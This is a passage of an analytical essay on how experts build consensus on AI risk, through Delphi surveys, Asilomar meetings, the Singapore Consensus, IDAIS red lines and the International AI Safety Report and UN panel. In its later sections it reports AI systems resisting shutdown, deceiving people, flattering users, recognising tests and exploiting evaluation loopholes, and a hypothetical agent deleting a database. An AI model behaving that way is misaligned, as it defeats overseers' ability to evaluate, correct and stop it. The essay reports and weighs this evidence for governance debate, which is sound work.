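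This also weakens a comparison by Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech. Thompson says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. Limits in those industries mostly concern deaths and accidents, and engineers can check their estimates against long records of failures. The Delphi figures are the beliefs of people who were chosen for their knowledge of AI risk and had no proven record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about calibration and say that 10 per cent is only a reference level for comparing risks, but they still use it to argue that the risks are intolerable.

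### Where the experts stayed apart

The study set a test of consensus only for vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90 per cent of ratings had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent (50 per cent in the supplement) had to match it exactly. The estimates of catastrophe are averages, and panellists differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

The panellists agreed much more about who is exposed. They reached consensus in 81 per cent of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because a median at the top of the scale means that at least half of the panellists chose the top rating, which nearly satisfies the second part of the test. The panel mostly rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and developers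 of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible.

Some disagreements came from the wording. One panellist asked whether to count all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Under the second option, whether a biased formula that keeps patients off a kidney transplant list counts as harmful depends on whether they would otherwise have had access to a better test. Others disagreed about whether users are "vulnerable" to an attack on an AI company when the attack affects them but never touches their devices. Further rounds can remove such disputes only if somebody settles the definitions. Charts and comments alone did not settle them, and panellists were still arguing about definitions in the later rounds.

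Clearer wording would not settle who ought to act. One panellist compared AI to a knife, arguing that holding manufacturers responsible for stabbings would only lead them to make blunt knives. Another compared it to social media, where users share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene. On unemployment, a panellist argued that chatbot makers owe call-centre workers no more than solar panel makers owe coal miners. Saeri and colleagues say that such disagreements are mostly about values, so more data will not resolve them.

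Some of the dispute over responsibility was still about definitions. The survey combined an actor's duty to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm in one rating. A panellist who rated governments "minimally responsible" for fraud explained that judges are not responsible for crimes. Someone who gave governments the top rating because they can pass laws might not disagree with that. Separate ratings for duty, ability and cause would have shown how much of the disagreement was real.

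The panel disagreed about harms without precedent, such as an AI system escaping human control, because experts have no past cases to draw on, unlike with cybercrime. One panellist thought that undetected misalignment made a catastrophe quite likely by 2030, while another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller economic and social harms. Each side could see the other's reasoning through rounds of comments, but these could not supply the missing evidence.

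The paper also recommends measures such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, but the panel did not rate specific measures. The panel agreed that governments are responsible, which does not settle what they should do. Readers may mistake the recommendations for the panel's verdict because many panellists are among the paper's 188 authors.

### Why AI welfare is missing from the main figure

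One of the 24 risks is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. Saeri and colleagues collected ratings for it but left it out of their main charts, because none of the ten areas of harm covers harm to an AI system. They had told panellists to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult.

Panellists also interpreted the question differently, with some considering harm to AI systems and others considering harm to people who wrongly believe that a chatbot is conscious. One panellist was more than 99.999 per cent sure that the risk amounts to nothing, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Panellists could not express that view on a five-level scale that stops at "catastrophic".

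Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant, but they include it in their claim that all 24 risks had more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. They should have left it out of that claim if the question was too unclear for the charts.

### Can language models replace the panel?

A Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and experts' time is expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried using language models instead of experts. They gave each of five copies of a model a different expert persona and the same evidence. Each copy made an estimate and explained it, another model summarised the answers, and the five copies could then revise their estimates.

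To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity tests. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. For the two most advanced models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. These checks used only one round, so they are evidence that the models can estimate well, but they don't test whether the Delphi procedure helps.

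The models were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The plausible ranges they gave contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on melting ice sheets, the models' estimates agreed with the experts' on most quantities. The largest gaps were in long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain. Estimates of an AI catastrophe have the same difficulties and can't be checked against known answers, so these results give little reason to trust a panel of models on that subject.

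Models may be more useful for testing questions before people answer them. In one of the cybersecurity studies, on ransomware, the models' written reasons showed that an ambiguous question had caused the gap between their estimates and the human experts'. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. A similar trial might have shown the Delphi team that some people would read $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year.

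## Workshops that end in a joint text, from Asilomar to Singapore

Unlike the experts in the Delphi study, workshop participants try to agree on a text that all or most of them support. They meet for a few days, usually behind closed doors. The organisers choose whom to invite, who writes the first draft, how much support a passage needs and what happens to passages that fall short. These choices often explain why a text is blunt on one subject and cautious on another, but readers of the finished text see little of them.

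### The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA

The model for many such meetings comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that the technique might turn a harmless microbe into one that causes cancer or resists antibiotics. In 1974, a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Paul Berg, a biochemist in the group, recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone observed the halt.

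In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the experiments could resume. According to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues), the organisers mainly invited scientists who did this research or planned to, along with people who could help assess its hazards. They didn't seek official government delegates. Twenty-one of the participants came from the news media.

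Small groups of specialists drafted recommendations before the conference, and the organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, participants argued over the draft, proposed changes and voted on the amended proposals by show of hands. The organisers then rewrote the text to reflect the votes and comments sent in afterwards. They left out section 5, which participants had not discussed and which mainly concerned American institutions.

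The organisers' final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the research resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. It defined four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Some experiments would have to wait, including any that copied genes for toxins.

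The biologists could accept this scheme without agreeing about the danger. Berg and colleagues wrote that their assessments of the risks "may differ", but that few people, if any, thought the method free of risk. New evidence could relax or tighten the precautions, which made them easier to accept both for people who found them excessive and for people who found them barely adequate. Participants also had reason to compromise because they wanted to get back to work and didn't want others to set the rules. Berg says that those who saw no danger turned out to be right, since hundreds of millions of experiments have caused no documented harm to public health.

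The conference did not address biological warfare, gene therapy or genetically modified crops. Berg defends this by saying that such uses were still far off, whereas scientists were already planning the experiments. The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns, and Time's *Doomsday* describes four lawyers lecturing the scientists on their legal responsibilities. But the summary statement contains little about wider consequences beyond a warning that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems. *Asilomar Conference* summarises the argument of some critics that the scientists sidelined social and ethical questions to persuade the public to let them control the technology.

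The scientists' agreement did not end the public dispute. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes about five years of angry hearings and town meetings, during which legislators drafted bills to govern laboratory research and opponents asked the courts to forbid it. Congress passed no restrictive law, but Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would work for disputes such as the one over embryonic stem cells, where commercial interests and moral or religious convictions are already entrenched. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025), an article on a campaigning website, reports that a conference for the 50th anniversary in 2025 produced no joint statement.

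### AI researchers go to Asilomar

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of leading AI researchers in 2008 to consider their field's long-term future. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009, after months of discussion by email and phone, and chose the location partly for its symbolism. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The group that examined these concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

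The word "overall" does not show how many panellists disagreed. Some wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and work out how likely it was, but the chairs do not say how many, or whether these panellists were less sceptical than the rest. The chairs also pointed out that their panel was under less pressure than the biologists had been. There was no moratorium to lift, and AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. About five years later, Selman noted in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

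The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico in 2015 for what CSER (2017), a research centre at Cambridge, calls a landmark conference. At the sequel, held at Asilomar in January 2017, the organisers wanted to find out whether the field had a shared vision.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the meeting's organisers produced its principles. Before the meeting, they compiled a long list of published views on how to manage AI, looked for overlaps, and turned these into draft principles, which they revised after surveying the attendees. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several rival versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all attendees which versions they supported and kept only those with at least 90 per cent support. Gizmodo reported that the discussions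 were often contentious, but 23 principles passed.

A threshold this high favours general wording. Suppose 97 out of 100 people support the sentence "Developers should test AI systems for dangerous abilities before release." If the sentence also requires an outside tester, five of them object and support falls to 92. If it then requires the release to wait for the result, another five object and support falls to 87, so the version that would most constrain a developer misses the threshold.

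The organisers also applied the threshold to each principle separately. With 100 voters, a principle can pass with ten people against it, so all 23 could pass despite 230 objections, enough for everyone in the room to have rejected two. The institute's account includes neither the individual votes nor the principles that failed, so readers can't tell how close the meeting came to this.

In one principle, the signatories agreed that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Two of the researchers who signed understood this very differently. Roman Yampolskiy thought the field should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld agreed with the wording but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists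 using AI.

Some principles were narrow instead of vague, which also makes them easier to accept. Two called for transparency, one when an AI system causes harm and the other when AI plays a part in a judicial decision. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) objected that this was far too little for a technology that would, according to the same document, transform life on Earth.

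### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss what AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, several governments' AI safety institutes, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also lists participants from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Everyone took part as an individual, not on behalf of an employer.

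A committee of eight researchers had prepared a draft before the meeting. They started from the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence and has the support of many governments, and from earlier lists of research priorities by companies, government bodies and academics. All participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person. The writers revised it several times to capture "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

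Song and colleagues mention no vote or threshold, so the writers apparently decided for themselves what counted as broad consensus. The list of contributors shows who took part, but it is weaker evidence that they all agreed with every line. The writers avoided disputes over terms such as "alignment" and "artificial general intelligence" by defining them in a table and saying that the definitions applied only to this document.

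They sorted the research into three areas:

| Area | Aim | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | To find out how likely and how severe the harm from a system is | Tests for dangerous abilities; more precise measurement; secure access for outside auditors that does not expose a model to theft |
| Development | To build systems that people can trust | Specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does |
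| Control | To watch over a system in use and intervene when necessary | Monitoring single systems; tracking AI across society; helping institutions adapt |

People agree more easily on research priorities than on policy because research commits them to less. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent can both want better ways to test whether a system might escape human control, even though they expect different results. No company has to delay a product because a topic is on the list, and topics can be added without removing others. The agreement might not have survived if the same people had been asked to divide a fixed budget.

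Companies may even gain from sharing the results, because an accident at one company could turn the public against all of them. Song and colleagues call such subjects "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to aviation safety information, on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate although they compete for customers. Examples in AI include methods for evaluating risks and for verifying that others are keeping to an agreement.

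The organisers limited the document to technical research, excluding policy research. They wrote that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. The document includes red lines as something for researchers to develop.

Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. In the resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also asked for ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research, a process that could drive the intelligence explosion the 2009 panel doubted. A companion report on AI agents, which can act with little supervision, sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent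 only the permissions it needs and being able to interrupt it.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the main report is "not a policy document", but it comes close in places. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse comparatively mature. The remaining needs are mainly common standards, adoption by companies, and safeguards that users can't easily remove. More research may help with the last of these. But if companies won't adopt safeguards that already work, governments have to decide whether to make them compulsory, a question outside the report's scope.

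### Chinese and Western scientists agree on red lines

Some of the people behind the Singapore Consensus had endorsed firm limits a year earlier. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are small meetings of prominent scientists, many from China and the West. The second took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua University.

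IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. An AI system could make copies of itself or upgrade itself only if people expressly agreed to this and helped. No system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. And none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

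The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the limits. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a red line. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

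Personal beliefs can't fully explain why one text contains such limits and the other doesn't, because Bengio and Xue took part in the Beijing meeting and also sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 Singapore Consensus. The two meetings had different remits and different participants otherwise. Singapore's organisers invited staff from the companies that red lines would constrain, and wanted a text on research that all sides could use. In Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists agreed on their statement on the first day. They presented it to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs on the second, when it was too late for the executives to soften it. The officials expressed enthusiasm, which did not commit them to anything.

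Flexible wording also made the red lines easier to agree on. An American and a Chinese scientist can both oppose an "undue" increase in an AI system's power without agreeing on what would be undue. Futurism criticized a later IDAIS statement as detailed about what governments should do but "relatively vague" about the risks. Such vagueness can help too, because people who fear different disasters can support the same audit.

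The fifth dialogue took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its main warning, that within a year even non-state actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. In 2024, IDAIS participants had said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, but by 2026 they assumed much of this ability and asked how to limit the damage.

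Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a Chinese news page, includes the full English text of the scientists' joint statement. The scientists called on governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capabilities. A model that crossed one would need testing before release and might be delayed. They wanted this in "a legal compact" because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. The delay matters most for models that anyone can download, since developers cannot recall them.

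The London participants focused on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, whom both the American and Chinese governments have reason to fear. That probably made agreement easier than it would have been on the two governments' own use of AI in cyberwarfare.

Organisers who want specific proposals can also drop the requirement of consensus. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on a 2025 workshop in Athens, groups possible red lines under seven headings, including lethal autonomous weapons and AI control of critical infrastructure. The organisers say that the specific red lines and recommendations "do not represent full consensus" but gathered "notable support". Dropping the requirement keeps ideas that a 90 per cent threshold might have removed, though "notable support" could mean a large majority or a vocal few.

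### Should NeurIPS lead?

Bommasani argued in 2025 that the field needed a more inclusive process, and that NeurIPS should provide it. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarizes it, but no established institution works to build agreement on what the evidence means for policy. NeurIPS attracted more than 16,000 people in 2024, including most kinds of AI researcher, and has a strong reputation outside the field. Government summits on AI, the obvious alternative, are too political. American vice president Kamala Harris spoke of "threats to humanity as a whole" at the first summit in 2023, while her successor, J.D. Vance, declined to talk about AI safety at the 2025 summit and spoke about opportunity instead.

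Bommasani proposes several low-cost trials. A standing working group would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at NeurIPS. For one year, the conference would invite papers that try to build consensus, for instance by explaining why studies conflict. It would also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the event. Two early subjects could be which tests of AI models are trustworthy and which measurements should determine whether a law applies to a model.

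Some AI researchers expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. One objection to seeking consensus is that they are too divided to reach it. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they built a consensus through the IPCC, and that nobody should give up before trying. People who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree that the field needs better measurement. They can also agree on how to reduce their uncertainty, as many already have by agreeing to assess the marginal risk of open models.

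The comparison with climate science is the weakest part of this reply, because AI researchers have no comparable record of measurements. The other two points are stronger, but they narrow the goal to agreement on tests and procedures, much like what researchers reached in Singapore. Researchers could still disagree as much as before about how dangerous AI is. Bommasani accepts part of this limit and would leave out broad questions such as whether governments should regulate AI now.

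The size of NeurIPS is another difficulty. At Asilomar in 1975, 155 people could amend a draft and vote on it in one session, but 16,000 cannot, so a working group would have to write the text and someone would have to choose its members. The rules would also cover the products of AI companies, which fund much of the conference and send many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can leave a paper to someone else, and it would be hard to find enough leading AI researchers with no ties to the companies.

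Even a narrow agreement on tests could have legal force. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect "the state of the art". Until researchers agree on which methods qualify, companies and regulators have to decide for themselves.

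## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

A regulator who has to judge whether a test of an AI model is "state of the art" needs someone to read and weigh the research. Assessment panels, which are groups of experts appointed to summarise the evidence for governments, do this work. Two now cover AI. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which has come out in three versions since 2024. The other belongs to the United Nations and published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first panel and co-chairs the second. Both include experts who disagree about AI's risks, but they have handled that disagreement differently.

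### The report that began at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a shared report on the science. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months later. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

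An independent team writes the International AI Safety Report. In 2026 the team had more than 30 members, mostly from universities and research organisations. Outside specialists review early drafts. A full draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, senior advisers who are leading researchers, and a panel of advisers nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers use the comments "where appropriate". According to the 2026 edition, the nominated advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

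Governments therefore have much less power over this text than over the climate panel's summaries, which their delegates approve line by line. A government that dislikes a sentence can hope its nominee will argue against it, but cannot block it. This makes it easier to publish quickly and to include findings that a government would rather not see. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to any of the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

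| Version | Experts involved | US nominee among the advisers | Companies invited to review | Separate page for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | Yes | No | Yes |
| First edition, January 2025 | 96 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | No | Yes | No |

For the interim version, Bengio kept companies out of the review to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee came from Sony. Bengio then opened the review to companies because they drive most advances in AI and publish much of the research on its risks. Their staff can comment but don't have the final say. The British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. Bengio writes that the government agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

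Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Japan, France, Germany and Britain, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States, which had nominated Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, to both earlier panels, is the only country on the 2025 list that is missing from the new one. Several experts at American universities still served as writers and senior advisers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sent reviewers. The US government has more direct authority over those companies than any other government does.

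### One recorded objection

The interim version has a page headed "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus among the nominated advisers and showed them a near-final draft. Advisers who still disagreed could have their objections printed. Of the 32 nominees, only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, which funded Irish research, did so.

Seoighe thought the report's tone was excessively negative, and that its language could suggest the outlook was bleak whatever people did, which might lead policymakers to take it less seriously. Seoighe also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. These objections concern emphasis and scope, and the page contains no objection to a particular finding about what AI can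 do or how dangerous it is.

Only one of the 32 nominees objected, but others may have disagreed with parts of the report without saying so, because they had to object in public, under their own name and their country's. Only nominees could object this way. The senior advisers included both Stuart Russell, one of whose warnings Field used in an experiment on AI researchers, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings. If either of them objected to a passage, that page would not show it.

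The two later editions have no such page. In the 2025 edition, the contributors say together that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The statement doesn't identify who disagrees or on which questions, so a reader has to look for the disagreements in the chapters.

The series has since moved away from what Seoighe asked for in one respect. The 2025 edition had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition omits them to focus on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly because the new UN panel was expected to cover the broader subjects. The narrower scope probably makes agreement easier, because researchers in AI safety and AI ethics no longer have to settle how much space each other's subjects deserve, but it also leaves that argument to the UN.

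### Loss of control in three versions

The interim version of the International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that they are causing harm. It reports broad agreement that the systems of early 2024 posed no significant risk of this because their abilities were too limited, but no agreement about future systems. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, others considered it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

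The International AI Safety Report also explained why this dispute was hard to resolve. Researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of losing control or for predicting when AI would have the relevant abilities. Mathematical studies had supported the idea of instrumental convergence, finding that many idealised agents would resist human interference and gather resources. But most of these studies assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals of real systems.

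Experiments gave mixed evidence about whether people could keep control of AI systems. Chatbots had learned to shift their stated opinions towards those of their users, and some AI systems had learned to create false beliefs in others without being told to, but better training had made some of the more capable recent models easier to control. The report found only weak support for the idea that the mathematical results would apply in realistic conditions. It added that losing control of some systems need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

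The International AI Safety Report presents the dispute over loss of control well. A minister who read it would learn the main positions, the evidence behind them and why the evidence had not settled the matter, but not how many experts held each position, because "some experts" could mean a handful or a majority. The report mentions that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement on extinction risk, but points out that the statement did not refer explicitly to loss of control, and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

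The 2025 edition again reported that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". The writers finished the text on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note saying that the results were relevant to several risks, including loss of control, but that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new dangers. The note kept the edition up to date and let Bengio comment on new evidence under his own name, an opportunity the other contributors did not have.

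The 2026 edition still does not treat loss of control as a present danger. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a short online summary, reports the writers' view that today's systems are not yet capable enough for a full loss of control, though the relevant skills are improving. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model can recognise a test, a poor result is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, so the finding about today's systems is also less reassuring.

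The 2026 edition also uses forecasts and scenarios, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the report, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically as AI speeds up AI research. Almost any expert could accept that list, but it is less useful to an official drawing up a budget, who needs to know which outcome to prepare for first.

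### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the 2026 edition is meant to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The first mistake could happen with rules based on computing power. The Biden administration's order applied to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. Since then, more of developers' improvements have come from techniques used after a model's initial training, such as letting it compute for longer before it answers. A threshold based only on training could miss a model that became dangerous through such techniques.

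AI's progress in cybersecurity shows the risk of waiting for long studies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software. The best score rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year, so a two-year study commissioned at the start of that period would have been unfinished at the end of it.

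The UN panel also describes an evidence dilemma. Its executive summary warns that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide, but does not mention the danger of entrenching bad rules. This framing favours acting early. One argument for it is that some mistakes are easier to undo than others. A parliament can repeal a rule, but a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. An opponent could reply that rules often outlive their purpose, and that companies and officials who have adapted to a rule may defend it even if it does little good.

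The dilemma leaves open which mistake is worse. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took a side when he introduced the panel's report on 1 July 2026, telling governments "do not wait", according to a UN transcript. This was a political judgement of a kind the panel cannot make under its mandate.

### How the UN panel came about

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 members from 37 countries to three-year terms. The United States voted against the appointments, but two of the members are from the United States because members serve as individuals and do not represent governments.

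The panel must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its mandate includes documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement. The mandate does not cover military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess lethal autonomous weapons, which participants in the Athens workshop had proposed as a red line.

The UN panel's independence was difficult to negotiate, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the talks. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel is run and more involvement in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies. They could not agree on detailed working principles, so they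 adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work these out themselves, whereas the climate panel has a plenary of governments to decide such matters.

The panel first met in March 2026 and had to finish its report before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, told reporters that they wrote the report in about a month and a half. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later reports.

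Some errors suggest that another round of review would have helped. The body of the report says that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as over 60 per cent and the date as 1945, and does not limit the claim to the United States. These errors do not undermine the main findings, and the panel calls the report preliminary. The first full report is due in 2027.

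### How the UN report marks doubt and disagreement

A disclaimer near the front says the content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The report has no minority statement and no confidence scale like the one climate scientists use, so readers can't tell whether all 40 members supported a given sentence or 25 did.

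Ressa described the process differently at the launch. She called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", but also said that a group like this builds towards the centre, which is a different procedure. Suppose five members rate how strongly a warning should be worded, from 1 to 5, and each picks a different number. The minimum they can all accept is 1, and the centre is 3. If the panel published the minimum, most members are more worried than the text suggests, whereas if it published the centre, some are less worried. The disclaimer fits the centre better, since it would have been unnecessary if the members had agreed unanimously on every finding.

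The panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on productivity and jobs, the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons, and the real-world effects of rules on AI. It also reports conflicting results in its economics section. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel suggests that different institutions may explain the contrast.

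It does the same for forecasts of economic growth. A cautious estimate is that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel also identifies the main source of disagreement. In one large forecasting study, most of the disagreement remained when the experts assumed the same pace of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how the labour market would absorb AI, and less about whether AI would advance.

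The UN panel writes that the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. It does not mention experts who think the danger implausible, and loss of control is not among the seven evidence gaps. Two years earlier, the interim version of the Safety Report had called the likelihood of extreme control failures highly contentious.

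Some of the change may reflect new evidence. In laboratory tests, AI systems have since violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which is more direct evidence than a theorem about random goals. But the claim has also changed: the interim version was about society being unable to constrain advanced agents, whereas the UN panel refers to losing control of "one or more" agents, without saying for how long or with what consequences. A coding agent that deletes a company's database before anyone can intervene might qualify. Someone who expects many such accidents could accept the panel's sentence and still consider a permanent takeover absurd. Readers comparing the two reports could easily conclude that experts now agree about the larger danger, but neither report shows this.

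### What the co-chairs emphasised

The co-chairs' public statements in July show differences that do not appear in the joint text. Bengio focused on control. In a United Nations press release (2026), he said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. At the launch, he also spoke about the power that AI could give to those who control it.

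Ressa spoke mainly about information. She said she is kept up at night by how quickly lies spread, which she experienced as a journalist in the Philippines, and that generative AI makes this faster, cheaper and more personal. In the press release, she says the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" are too high. Calling them too high is a value judgement that goes further than the report. When a reporter asked what would happen if governments ignored the panel, she said journalists would have to take the matter to the public, and made clear that she was not speaking as a panel chair.

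Bengio told reporters that the panel's task was to lay out "the facts that scientists can observe". Much of the argument over loss of control depends on separating those facts from what people infer from them. Scientists have observed models deceiving people and resisting shutdown in laboratories. The claim that much more capable systems would do so outside the laboratory, and that people would be unable to stop them, is an inference. Bengio's statement about guarantees falls between observation and inference. Nobody can guarantee safety, but this holds whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand or one in five. People with very different estimates can therefore sign such a statement, and a government cannot use it to determine which of them is right.

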